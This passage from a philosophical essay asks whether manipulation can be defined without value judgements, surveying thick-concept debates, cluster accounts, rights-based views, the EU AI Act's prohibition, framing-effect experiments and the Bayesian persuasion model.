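R. M. Hare, one of McDowell's targets, denied the second premise. He thought an outsider could notice what the cases already covered by the word have in common and apply it to new ones, as people do with other words. McDowell's supporters answer that those cases resemble one another only in ways an evaluator can see. But a main reason for believing this is that it would explain the outsider's failure, and Hare doesn't think she would fail.

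The argument is also less convincing for "manipulation" than for "chaste". Williams held that people who have mastered a thick concept largely agree about new cases. But people who object strongly to manipulation disagree about the nurse and about surgeons who quote survival rates. If they can't reliably apply the word to new cases either, the outsider's difficulty may only show that the word is vague.

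Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that one must disapprove of manipulation to recognize it. Williams allowed that an anthropologist could learn a word like "chaste" by grasping its point in imagination. Someone who thinks all is fair in love and business could similarly predict what others will call manipulative by imagining that she shared their objections, which requires her to understand a value judgement but not to make it herself.

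### Separating the evaluation from the description

Many philosophers think that the outsider would fail and that we can still divide the meaning into a description and an evaluation. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, whose proposals the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, do this in two ways. One is to leave the description unfinished. For example, they say that to call a distribution just is to say that it is good, and that it has some features, which the word doesn't specify, that make any distribution with them good. On the same pattern, "she manipulated him" would mean roughly:

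- what she did was bad;
- there are some features of the way it worked on his mind that make any influence with those features bad.

The outsider can't apply this because she doesn't know which features make influence bad. But it isn't mysterious, since it uses only the ordinary idea of badness and a general description of the relevant kind of feature.

The other way is to put a second evaluation inside the description. Elstein and Hurka analyse a courageous act as, roughly, one that is good because the person accepts a risk of harm to themselves for the sake of goods that outweigh that harm. Applying this analysis requires judging which goods are worth the risk. On the same pattern, manipulation might be defined as influence that is bad because it produces undeserved guilt or disproportionate fear. This is close to the definitions based on faulty feelings, but it adds the judgement that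 the influence is bad.

A third pattern, from Stephen Burton, fits the harmless cases. In his analysis, courage is goodness in virtue of some *particular instance* of sticking to one's guns despite great personal risk. Not every instance of doing so is courageous, because whether an instance is good depends on further circumstances that aren't part of the word's meaning. Similarly, we could say that an act is manipulative if it is pro tanto bad in virtue of a particular instance of swaying someone by something other than reasons. The candidate in the suit sways the interviewers in this way, but doing so isn't bad in his case, so he doesn't manipulate them. This is the answer most people want, but to reach it we have to judge whether there is anything wrong with wearing the suit, which the definition was supposed to help us decide.

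These analyses answer McDowell's claim about meaning, but they are little help to someone who wants a value-free test, because on all three patterns a person must still make a value judgement before applying the word.

Other philosophers take the evaluation out of the meaning. Pekka Väyrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the view that evaluation is part of the conventional meaning of such words from the view that it is only a typical feature of their use. Väyrynen defended a version of the second view in a 2013 book. On that view, "manipulation" conveys disapproval because people usually mention manipulation to complain about it.

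Words associated with values that some speakers reject are useful evidence about whether a value judgement is part of a word's meaning. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must accept that it is rude, and so must condemn it. A common reply is that, by the same reasoning, an overt sexual display is lewd, and so bad in some way. But plenty of people accept that a performance is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it.

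We can construct a similar chain for manipulation:

1. His friends influenced him by deliberately hiding what they were doing.
2. So they manipulated him.
3. So they did something that was bad in some way.

Someone who helped to plan the surprise party accepts the first statement and rejects the third, so he has to reject one of the two steps. If disapproval is part of the meaning of "manipulation", he should say that hiding what they were doing wasn't enough to make it manipulation. If disapproval comes only from how the word is used, he can admit that they manipulated their friend and deny that this was bad.

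Most people in his position would probably say "that wasn't manipulation", which seems to favour the first answer. But people often reject a word because of what it suggests, even when it is true of what they did. A cook who dislikes the word "prune" may insist that she is serving dried plums, but she is still serving prunes. Experiments can help show how ordinary speakers classify influence they approve of.

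### Wood's case for neutral words

Wood argues that we would generally do better to use words like "manipulation", "coercion" and "exploitation" in a non-moralized sense. He thinks that a moral argument should do more than express the speaker's feelings or intuitions. It should point to "objective facts about a situation that give us good reasons for condemning" or approving of something, and a word that already contains the condemnation can't do this.

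Wood's *Exploitation* (1995) shows how a related word might be defined without a moral judgement. To exploit someone is to make use of her, or of her abilities, by taking advantage of a vulnerability. Wood states separately the belief that leads us to condemn exploitation, which is that it is shameful to take advantage of people in this way and degrading to be taken advantage of. A factory owner who rejects this belief could still agree that he exploits his workers.

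The approach handles the interrogator case well. The interrogator manipulated the terrorist, which may be a reason against what he did, and he saved many lives, which is a reason for it. We can still call what he did manipulation, however we weigh the two reasons.

This argument seems decisive against defining manipulation as wrongful influence, but it is weaker against treating manipulation as a thick concept. "Because it was cruel" can explain why an act was wrong, since there are many other ways of acting wrongly. A thick concept of manipulation could likewise explain a wrong by identifying what sort of wrong it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Wood's target is the fully moralized definition. One could explain why the word sounds bad without making a moral judgement part of its meaning, for example by linking manipulation to deception, which we have independent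 reasons to dislike.

Wood's conclusion is also advice about how to use the word "manipulation". A person could accept it and still believe that most speakers use the word to condemn, just as someone could recommend using "murder" for all killing without thinking the word already means that. Christian Coons and Michael Weber address the current meaning, arguing that people can wonder whether anything is right or wrong without wondering whether manipulation exists, which suggests that the concept has a purely descriptive core. But sceptics about morality don't usually doubt that murders happen either, and "murder" was Wood's example of a moralized word. Jongepier and Klenk add that the concept might include only the speaker's disapproval, and a moral sceptic can accept that speakers disapprove of things.

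If McDowell is right, Wood's advice has a further difficulty. Iago's influence may be objectionable because it causes false beliefs, and the daughter's because her father doesn't deserve the guilt. A critic can follow Wood by citing these facts one at a time, but then there may be no single neutral fact that the word "manipulation" names.

### Two people who agree on the facts

Suppose two nurses, Ana and Luis, watch the surgeon tell her patient that 90% of patients survive the operation. They agree that she chose this figure because it would make him more likely to consent, that he didn't notice its effect on him, and that the operation was his best chance. But they disagree about whether she manipulated him: Ana says she did, and Luis says she didn't.

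If "manipulation" means wrongful influence, they disagree about whether the surgeon acted wrongly, all things considered. Neither can use the word as evidence on that question, and Ana will have to withdraw it if she decides that the patient's health justified the surgeon's wording.

If manipulation only has to be pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it which other reasons can outweigh, Ana and Luis can both believe that the surgeon did the right thing. They still have a smaller moral disagreement. Ana thinks the surgeon should have preferred a balanced wording if it would have worked equally well, and Luis thinks the surgeon had no reason to prefer it.

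The presumptive definition differs because it needs a description of the kind of influence it covers. If that description is neutral and precise, the agreed facts settle whether the surgeon manipulated the patient, and one of the nurses is wrong. The nurses can then argue about whether the benefit to the patient defeats the presumption, which is a separate moral question.

On the thick view, Ana may be right about something that no further neutral fact would prove. Williams thought people could use thick concepts to help one another. Hearing from a friend that an action would be cowardly can be a discovery, whereas hardly anyone would conclude that abortion is wrong just because a professor qualified in the subject says so. Ana might help Luis in this way by comparing the surgeon to a salesman who quotes only the flattering figure. If Luis still sees nothing to object to, he may not share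 the outlook that gives the word its point. Williams allowed that in such a case one person's statement could be true in her own ethical language while the other had no way to assert or deny it. But his example was an isolated traditional society, and two nurses on the same ward are unlikely to differ so much in outlook.

Elstein and Hurka can describe the disagreement more simply. Ana thinks choosing a figure for its pull is one of the features that make influence bad, and Luis doesn't.

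If the disapproval comes only from how people use the word, Ana and Luis may not disagree about whether there was manipulation. Luis could say, "If you only mean that she picked the figure to sway him, I agree, but I don't think there was anything wrong with it." Wood would encourage him to talk like this. Ana and Luis would still have to work out what "manipulation" means without the criticism, and they would learn little about that from people who avoid the word whenever they approve of an influence.

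## The view that no definition is to be had, or needed

Ana and Luis may disagree about whether the surgeon manipulated her patient because "manipulate" has no exact meaning. Several philosophers have concluded this because one definition after another has failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides them into two camps. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen hold that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures the concept of manipulation. Anne Barnhill, Sophie Gibert and Cass Sunstein suggest that we can deal with the questions we care about without a precise definition.

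One could accept that manipulation cannot be defined without accepting that it needs no definition, and vice versa. A parliament may have to define "vehicle" for a traffic law even though the ordinary word is vague. Cooks manage without a definition of water even though chemists have one.

### Combinatorial vagueness

Some words are vague because they depend on a scale. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, but hair is all that matters. In 1995 Ackerman argued that "manipulation" is vague in another way, which she called "combinatorial vagueness". Several features count towards using the word, and nothing settles which combinations are enough. Her list includes inhibiting rational deliberation, playing on non-rational impulses, deception, pressure, shrewdness and being unethical. She holds that no single feature is sufficient or necessary. If she is right, each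 of the earlier definitions relies on a feature that often counts towards manipulation but does not always.

The last feature on the list matters most for whether manipulation can be defined by facts alone. On Ackerman's account, an act can be manipulation without being unethical, but its being unethical can decide whether a borderline act counts as manipulation. The two versions of the interrogator case fit this account. When he flatters the terrorist and lies to her, he is deceptive and shrewd and plays on her impulses, so the word applies even if he does nothing wrong. When he only makes her feel guilty about her victims, his conduct has fewer of the features, and his acting rightly may be enough to stop us calling it manipulation. On this account, two observers with different moral views could disagree about a borderline case without either misusing the word.

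The list doesn't explain why these features belong together. A man who hides his income from the tax office may be shrewd, deceptive and unethical, but few people would say he manipulates anyone.

### Operating a person like a machine

Cohen's explanation, in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), is that we see manipulation through a metaphor he calls "mechanification", in which influencing a person looks like operating a machine. The tax cheat doesn't operate anyone this way, so the metaphor doesn't fit him.

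Cohen observes that giving reasons and influencing people in other ways are usually mixed. A doctor explaining a diagnosis, for example, also speaks in some tone of voice and has to mention something first. We therefore can't identify manipulation by separating the two. As the features of an influence change, at some point we begin to see it as manipulation, and Cohen holds that this perception constitutes the concept.

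Cohen gives the example of someone who tells a partner, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" This could be a reminder of the consequences of refusing, an attempt at pressure, or an outright threat, depending on how the two people read each other's intentions, seriousness and vulnerability. In another of his examples, a man called Smith lies to a passer-by to get rid of him. Cohen thinks this is a good example of lying but a poor example of manipulation, because Smith takes no interest in how the passer-by's mind works and has no further use for him.

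Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, lists ten criteria for manipulation, none of them necessary. Instances resemble one another as members of a family do, without all sharing any one feature, and the more criteria an instance meets, the closer it is to a typical case. The criteria apply to two of the test cases roughly as follows.

| Criterion | The obvious guilt trip | Dressing up for an interview |
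|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | Yes, if the daughter only wants the guilt to work | Partly, since the candidate wants an effect |
| Intensity of intention | Yes, if she is set on the car | Weak |
| Getting into the target's head | Yes, she knows what he fears as a father | Hardly, since any interviewer would get the same suit |
| Exploiting a psychological vulnerability | Yes | Slightly |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | Disputed, since he thinks it over | Yes, it bypasses reasoning |
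| Lack of transparency | No | No |
| Effect on the target | Yes, he feels bad and spends the money | Little, unless they hire the wrong person |
| Acting for the influencer's own sake | Yes | Yes |
| Making the target a pawn in a grand plan | No | No |
| Low expectation of such influence | Depends on the family | No |

The daughter meets most of the criteria and the candidate meets few, so the daughter counts as more manipulative, as most people would say. Unlike most of the earlier definitions, the account reaches this result without requiring her to hide anything and without first deciding how guilty her father should feel.

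But counting the criteria an act meets doesn't settle whether it is manipulation, because the criteria have no fixed weights and Cohen leaves it to perception to determine which combinations qualify. The friends who plan a surprise party are set on their plan, hide it, give their friend a false belief, assign him a role he knows nothing about and do something he doesn't expect. They meet about as many criteria as the daughter does. Cohen can accept that they manipulate him, but someone could deny it and still agree with Cohen about every item on the list. Cohen expects disagreements over examples and thinks some of them are legitimate. This account probably fits how people talk, but it gives Ana and Luis no way to settle their argument.

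### Which criteria are matters of fact

Cohen wants a purely descriptive concept of manipulation, and most of his criteria suit that aim. They concern facts about the people involved: what the influencer intends, how much she wants it, whom it is for, and whether the target knows what the influencer is doing. We may still need to agree on thresholds. Vulnerability and rational control fit less easily, because both seem to require a standard of good thinking.

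The effect on the target raises another difficulty. The encyclopedia's test is whether the effects are *unwanted*. At noon, the heart patient whose nurse flirts with him doesn't want his medicine, but he takes it to please her, and by evening he is glad he did. His wishes at noon and in the evening are both facts, but someone has to choose which of them makes the effect wanted or unwanted. We could ask what he would want on ideal reflection, but then someone would have to define ideal reflection.

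Expectation, like Nozick's "expected course of events", can mean what is usual or what is proper. Cohen excuses the candidate's suit partly because dressing up is "sensible and normative behavior", and he adds that wearing just anything could be disrespectful. The suit is both usual and proper, so the example doesn't show which sense he needs. A daughter who sighs at her father every Friday until he pays for something is doing what is usual but not proper. He expects it by now, and if expecting something only means predicting it, her tactic becomes less manipulative the more often she uses it.

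Cohen also notes that an offer of sex can seem manipulative where an offer of money would not, and that between lovers it may be the other way round. Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that immoral manipulation violates the terms of a relationship seems to explain this better than what is usual in each relationship does, since a manager who regularly offers sex for favours doesn't make his offers less manipulative by repeating them. The terms of a relationship include what people owe each other.

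The metaphor may not be neutral either, since "you treat me like a machine" is a complaint. Cohen (2025) argues in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* that seeing manipulation as mechanification doesn't make it as disrespectful as treating people as objects. Even if he is right, whether people approve of an influence may affect whether they see its target as a machine being operated. The husband whose wife nags him into seeing a doctor feels worked on until the doctor finds something, and persuaded afterwards. If he perceives the nagging differently because he now approves of it, a concept that consists in this perception isn't purely descriptive.

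### Is manipulation typically bad?

To support his claim that manipulation isn't typically bad, Cohen describes an ordinary morning full of it. You set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed. Your toothpaste contains a white pigment that only makes it look as if it cleans well. You give your grouchy landlord a big smile because you need to stay on his good side. Cohen also argues that manipulation is often essential for politeness and protecting people's privacy, as when a host steers the conversation away from a guest's divorce.

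Critics can reply that Cohen isn't using "manipulation" in its ordinary sense, since someone who says "you manipulated me" isn't complaining about a smile on the stairs. He can't simply answer that he is free to use the word as he likes, because he says himself that a theory of manipulation should fit ordinary intuitions.

Whether manipulation is *typically* bad also depends on what counts as manipulation. Most of it is harmless if every calculated smile counts, but much more of it is bad if we include only cases close to the prototype, such as Iago's. Since Cohen denies that there is a sharp boundary, there is no correct set of cases for working out what is typical.

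Cohen also claims that if manipulation isn't inherently bad, the concept can't be a moralized one. The inference is valid, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks disapproval is part of what "manipulation" means. They will deny that the smile is manipulation and ask why his harmless examples count as evidence.

### Naming the troubling feature

Barnhill offers a way to avoid this dispute. In 2022 she argued that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the "specific feature(s)" that led someone to call an influence manipulative, and then asking whether influence of that kind is a problem.

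Sunstein's *Defining Manipulation* describes a social media platform that aims to maximize engagement, using AI to learn which videos each user is most likely to click on, whether they concern tennis, the latest conspiracy theory or certain kinds of sex. A critic who calls this manipulative invites an argument about the word. She could say instead that the platform collects information users didn't agree to share, recommends false stories, or keeps teenagers awake. An investigator can check each of these complaints, and they call for different remedies.

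This separates facts from verdicts, as Allen Wood wanted, without requiring a neutral definition. But the troubling feature may itself be a matter of judgement. For example, if asked what bothers him about his daughter's sighs, the father may say that she made him feel guiltier than he deserved to feel.

Features may also be objectionable only in combination. Friends know our weaknesses, salesmen want our money, and people planning a surprise party keep secrets from us. Someone who secretly uses a friend's weakness to get her money combines all three features, though each might be unobjectionable alone. Barnhill could treat the combination as the troubling feature. But a critic who collected enough of these combinations would be close to having a cluster account like Cohen's.

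### Gibert's appeal to other rights

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), Gibert makes the stronger claim that when manipulation is wrong, this isn't because of anything about manipulation as such. In the article's introduction, reprinted by the German social-science site Soziopolis (2023), she rejects what she calls the Reasoning View, which holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning. On her own Reductive View, it is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right the target has against interference.

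Parmer (2024) replies to Gibert in *Manipulation in Work and Play* and describes the cases she relies on. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the suits' high prices will make him willing to pay more for a tie. A lawyer chooses an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe until he starts making risky plays. All three make somebody's reasoning worse. Gibert thinks none of them wrongs anyone, so making someone's reasoning worse can't be what makes manipulation wrong.

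Parmer answers that these tactics are morally controversial, and that even if they are permissible, the conventions of competition may exempt them from a general rule against manipulation. In another case, a negotiator gets a hostage-taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Gibert observes that nobody owes the hostage-taker an apology. Parmer replies that nobody owes him one for locking him up either, although locking people up is normally wrong. The lack of an apology therefore doesn't settle whether manipulation is innocent when it infringes no other right.

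A harder question for Gibert is whether there are enough rights to cover the wrongful cases. Molly and her friend Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of such rights and would have to explain why people have a right not to be misled but no right not to be manipulated. The encyclopedia likewise says that Gibert needs independent reasons to believe in whatever rights she appeals to.

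A right not to be misled is at least familiar from consumer law. The case of Janice, who cancels her trip because of her father's fears, is harder. Her father may be telling the truth, and she is free to go. Gibert could say that the father infringes no right and does nothing wrong, but many people won't accept that. Gibert could instead propose a right not to be made to feel excessive guilt, but then we need to know how much guilt is excessive, as we did when trying to define manipulation.

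Parmer also doubts that rights are easier to settle than definitions. One of the rights in question is a right against manipulation, and finding out whether people have it would require analysing what manipulation is.

According to the encyclopedia, Massimo Renzo, who has published a criticism of Gibert's view, argues that manipulation is distinctively wrong because it makes a person's rational powers serve the manipulator's ends, which is a special way of using her as a mere means. He thinks this is true even when the manipulator is kind. Someone who manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner still imposes his own end on her, namely that she achieve hers.

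If Renzo is right, manipulation wrongs people even when it violates no other right. But the basketball player also turns her opponent's decisions to her own ends, and Gibert will say that the opponent has no complaint. Their disagreement seems to be about whether the rules of the game excuse something that would otherwise be wrong, or whether it needs no excuse.

### A legal right without an exact definition

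Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept of manipulation, but in 2025 he proposed a legal right against certain forms of it. He argues that, for such a right, an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. He applies the idea to artificial intelligence, deepfakes and "sludge", his word for deliberate efforts to make an action harder than it needs to be so that people won't take it.

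Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is wrong because it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity, and because it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are directly at stake. Both reasons are value judgements, but a legislature can make them once, when it decides what to ban. An inspector can then count clicks to check whether a company has made a subscription harder to cancel than to start.

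The European Union's AI Act is less concrete. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use certain techniques, including "manipulative" ones, to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. It doesn't define "manipulative", but the prohibition also depends on other conditions.

| Words of the prohibition | Fact or judgement |
|---|---|
| "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" | Mostly fact, since experiments can show what people notice |
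| "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Deception is mostly fact, but "manipulative" calls for judgement |
| "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour | Aim and effect are facts, but "distorting" implies a standard |
| "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | Judgement about both the amount and what counts as informed |
| a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" | Fact, once there is a baseline |
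| "significant harm", caused or reasonably likely | Judgement about what is harmful and how much is significant |

An authority has to establish a technique, a distorted decision and actual or likely harm, so the law can work even if each is somewhat vague. The harm condition also excludes many trivial cases. A chatbot that makes a lonely user feel guilty for ending a conversation may be manipulative by most accounts, but its owner breaks this rule only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. AI researchers consider similar features, namely incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

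In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices. They describe manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aimed, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy and free choice, for instance by exploiting cognitive biases. Lawful persuasion, by contrast, is open about its aims and leaves people able to judge for themselves. This is useful to companies, but it defines one disputed term using others, since philosophers disagree about when influence undermines autonomy. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice decides the final interpretation.

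The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's penalty rules have applied since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks the prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing it. They can ask engineers what a system was built to do and test how it affects people's choices, but they will still have to decide how well a person must be able to reason before her decision counts as informed.

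## Are standards of good reasoning value judgements?

An official who asks whether a decision was informed has to apply a standard of good reasoning, and so does anyone who defines manipulation by faulty beliefs, unfitting feelings or interference with a person's reasons. Telling someone they are reasoning badly is a criticism. If that criticism expresses a value judgement, these definitions rely on value judgements as moralized definitions do, though of a different kind. They look more neutral because they avoid the words "right" and "wrong".

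### Which reasons?

Reasoning well usually means responding to one's reasons, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight notions of reason that a definition could use, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential ones. Suppose Nadia, an engineer, discovers that her employer falsifies safety tests and decides to report it. She believes the law protects her job, but it doesn't, and her employer would dismiss her for reporting it. A colleague who wants no trouble keeps telling her how much her manager has done for her, until she feels too disloyal to go ahead.

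A prudential reason concerns Nadia's own interests, and a moral reason concerns, roughly, what she owes to other people. Either kind is objective if it depends on the facts and subjective if it depends on her beliefs about them. Nadia has an objective prudential reason to keep quiet, because she will lose her job if she doesn't. She has no subjective prudential reason to do so, because she thinks her job is safe. She has both an objective and a subjective moral reason to report the tests, since people could get hurt.

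As with the con man and the thief, whether the colleague manipulates Nadia depends on which reasons count. He leads her away from what she has moral reason to do, but towards what serves her objective self-interest. Massimo Renzo would add that she keeps quiet for the wrong reason, since her debt to the manager isn't what makes silence prudent. On that view the colleague does manipulate her, but only if we judge that gratitude shouldn't weigh so much in her decision.

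A definition of manipulation that refers to moral reasons contains a value judgement, whether or not standards of rationality are value judgements. It is harder to tell whether a definition contains one if it refers only to prudential reasons and standards for belief.

### Four accounts of rational standards

On one account, claims about good reasoning concern what people ought to think or do, and we can't translate them into claims about what is the case. Psychologists might show that people in love overrate their partners' honesty, but someone could accept that finding without concluding that such people should trust their own judgement less. If this account is right, no definition that mentions faulty beliefs or feelings is value-free. It might still be free of *moral* values, which would be worth having, at least for beliefs. People who disagree about marriage, honour and revenge can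 agree that Othello should have asked for better evidence than a handkerchief.

Another account defines good reasoning as whatever helps a person achieve their own goals. The psychologists Sher and McKenzie come close to this view in *Framing effects and rationality*, where they write that rational norms exist to guide us "towards our cognitive goals".

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) describe an experiment that shows how this could work. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people, and this combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss,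 which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That is $10 better whatever happens. To see that most of these people chose badly, we only need to know that they wanted more money, and we don't need to think money is good.

A definition of manipulation could follow this pattern and require that the influence make the target's choices serve her own aims less well. An observer could apply it without sharing her aims. But an influencer can change those aims, just as Ruth could change Daniel's standards. The definition can also exclude cases where someone is deceived into a comforting belief. Suppose a dying man cares more about comfort than truth, and his nephew forges a letter in which the man's estranged son forgives him. The forgery serves the man's aims well, so it doesn't meet the definition, yet many people would call it manipulation, even if it was kind.

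We could instead identify good reasoning with something measurable, such as reliability. A way of forming beliefs is reliable if it mostly produces true ones, and a manipulator might be someone who gets the target to rely on a less reliable method, such as trusting whoever sounds most confident. But that method may work well among colleagues and badly in a car showroom, so someone has to choose which situations to count when measuring reliability. Someone also has to decide how to weigh different mistakes. A smoke alarm that never misses a fire but goes off whenever anyone makes toast isn't simply better or worse than one that gives fewer false alarms but misses one fire in fifty. And we can't count how often a feeling of guilt is correct unless we already know when people should feel guilty. Coherence is also measurable, and it avoids some of these difficulties because we can check it without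 knowing which beliefs are true.

Finally, a definition can refer to someone's standards without endorsing them, as Robert Noggle's definition does with the influencer's standards. A definition could also use a public standard. For example, a hospital might require surgeons to give both the survival figure and the mortality figure, and count any other presentation as manipulative. An inspector who thought the rule was silly could still apply it. Such a definition is value-free whether or not standards of good reasoning are value judgements. But the hospital presumably chose the rule because it thought patients ought to hear both figures. Another hospital could require survival figures only, and an inspector could apply that rule just as neutrally.

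### What consistency catches

The most promising neutral standard is therefore consistency, a minimal standard that nearly everyone already accepts. It requires only that people's choices fit together, and leaves open what they should want and how much they should fear. Tversky and Kahneman discuss a form of it called invariance, which requires that two descriptions of the same problem lead to the same choice. They report that theorists had challenged other rules of rational choice but all accepted this one.

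The surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive seems to be relying on a failure of invariance, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. The classic evidence comes from *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), in which McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read the statistics as chances of living. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and recovery period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Others read the same statistics as deaths, with 10 of 100 people dying during surgery or the recovery period and none dying during radiation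 treatment.

In Tversky and Kahneman's combined figures, 18% of the 247 respondents who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to nothing seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. Experienced doctors were as susceptible to the difference in wording as patients were.

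McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more attractive when respondents knew which treatment was which, and when they read average life expectancies instead of the chances of being alive at various times. Neither reaction violates invariance, which applies only when the information stays the same. Naming a treatment gives respondents information about it, and an average leaves out how the deaths are spread over the years.

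Later studies mostly support the basic finding. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports a survey of doctors and recently hospitalized patients in Geneva. They judged a new drug after reading that it raised survival from 94% to 96%, that it lowered mortality from 6% to 4%, that it reduced mortality by a third, or all three. The framing biased doctors and patients to a similar degree.

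Researchers have repeated a related experiment more often. A disease will kill 600 people, and officials can choose between a programme that saves 200 for certain and one that has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain programme. When the same programme is described as one under which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 36 research teams repeated the experiment and found the effect, though it was distinctly smaller than in the original study. An atlas of replications, FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, lists four further attempts to repeat findings from the original 1981 article and records them all as successful.

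One possible explanation was that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions wouldn't be equivalent. David Mandel found that adding the word "exactly" reduced the effect. Joe and Leif repeated his experiment with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong effect when the text included "exactly" (*Exactly*, Data Colada blog, 2013).

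The evidence about real patients is weaker. *Describing treatment effects to patients. How they are expressed makes a difference* (2003), a review, found that framing effects were still present but less convincing in well-designed studies and in studies of actual decisions. The surgeon may therefore have less influence over her patient than the laboratory results suggest.

Even when the effect is strong, we can't use consistency to tell which figure led people astray, because it counts equally against both. We could try to find out by giving people both figures. In an experiment of this kind, reported in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw only survival rates and people who saw both figures were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality rates. If seeing both is the baseline, the mortality figure pushed people away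 from surgery, and the surgeon's wording may have left her patient about as inclined to choose it as a fuller description would have. This is a single simulated decision, and the baseline assumes that patients ought to hear both figures. But that assumption is modest, and the review also recommends giving the information in more than one way.

### When the wording is itself information

Sher and McKenzie raise a deeper objection. People don't choose their words at random, so a listener can learn something from which of two equivalent descriptions a speaker uses. Suppose surgeons can say of an operation either that "90% survive" or that "10% die", and they consider it advisable for half of their patients. They say "90% survive" to 80% of those patients and to 40% of the rest. Out of 100 patients, 60 will hear "90% survive", and the surgeon favours the operation for 40 of them, or two-thirds.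 The other 40 will hear "10% die", and the surgeon favours it for only 10 of them, or one-quarter.

A patient who trusts surgeons and knows how they talk has good reason to be more willing in the first case. Sher and McKenzie conclude that rational people need to respond the same way to two descriptions only if both carry the same information, which logically equivalent descriptions may fail to do. They find strong evidence that speakers reveal relevant information through how they describe a single proportion, such as a survival rate. They are less sure that this matters in the disease problem.

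By this revised standard, the surgeon's patient may not be making a mistake. The surgeon does think he should have the operation, and her wording accurately signals that. The case changes if she would quote the survival figure whatever she thought, because he might then mistake her words for a recommendation. We can still say that she exploited an inconsistency if he was responding only to the pleasant sound of "survive". Most people who call the surgeon manipulative haven't checked whether he was responding to the sound of the word or to the recommendation it implied, though experiments could show which.

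As Tversky and Kahneman state it, invariance applies to descriptions that the person choosing would regard, on reflection, as describing the same problem. This makes the standard fairly neutral, since she decides what counts as the same. But if she says, after reflection, that a surgeon who talks about survival and one who talks about death are telling her different things, she can choose differently in the two cases without violating invariance.

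### What consistency misses

Someone can also satisfy every requirement of consistency and still end up doing what another person wanted. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she could go either way, and the model assumes she convicts.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

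The prosecutor chooses which investigation to conduct, for instance which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The law requires him to report the full result, so he can't lie or hide anything. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

If he finds out nothing, the judge acquits everybody, because 30% is less than 50%. If he conducts an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He can do better with an investigation that always flags a guilty defendant but also flags some of the innocent ones. Let *x* be the probability that it flags an innocent defendant. By Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of guilt in the light of the evidence, the judge should think after a flag:

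probability of guilt = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*x*)

She convicts if this is at least 0.5. That requires 0.7*x* to be no more than 0.3, so *x* can be at most 3/7. The prosecutor wants as many flags as possible, so he chooses exactly 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

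The judge convicts all 60 defendants whom the investigation flags, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

No investigation could produce more convictions than this. A rational person can't expect evidence to move her belief in one direction, so the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average the original 30%. Here she is 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.3. If she convicted in more than 60% of cases and was at least 50% sure of guilt each time, the average would be above 30%.

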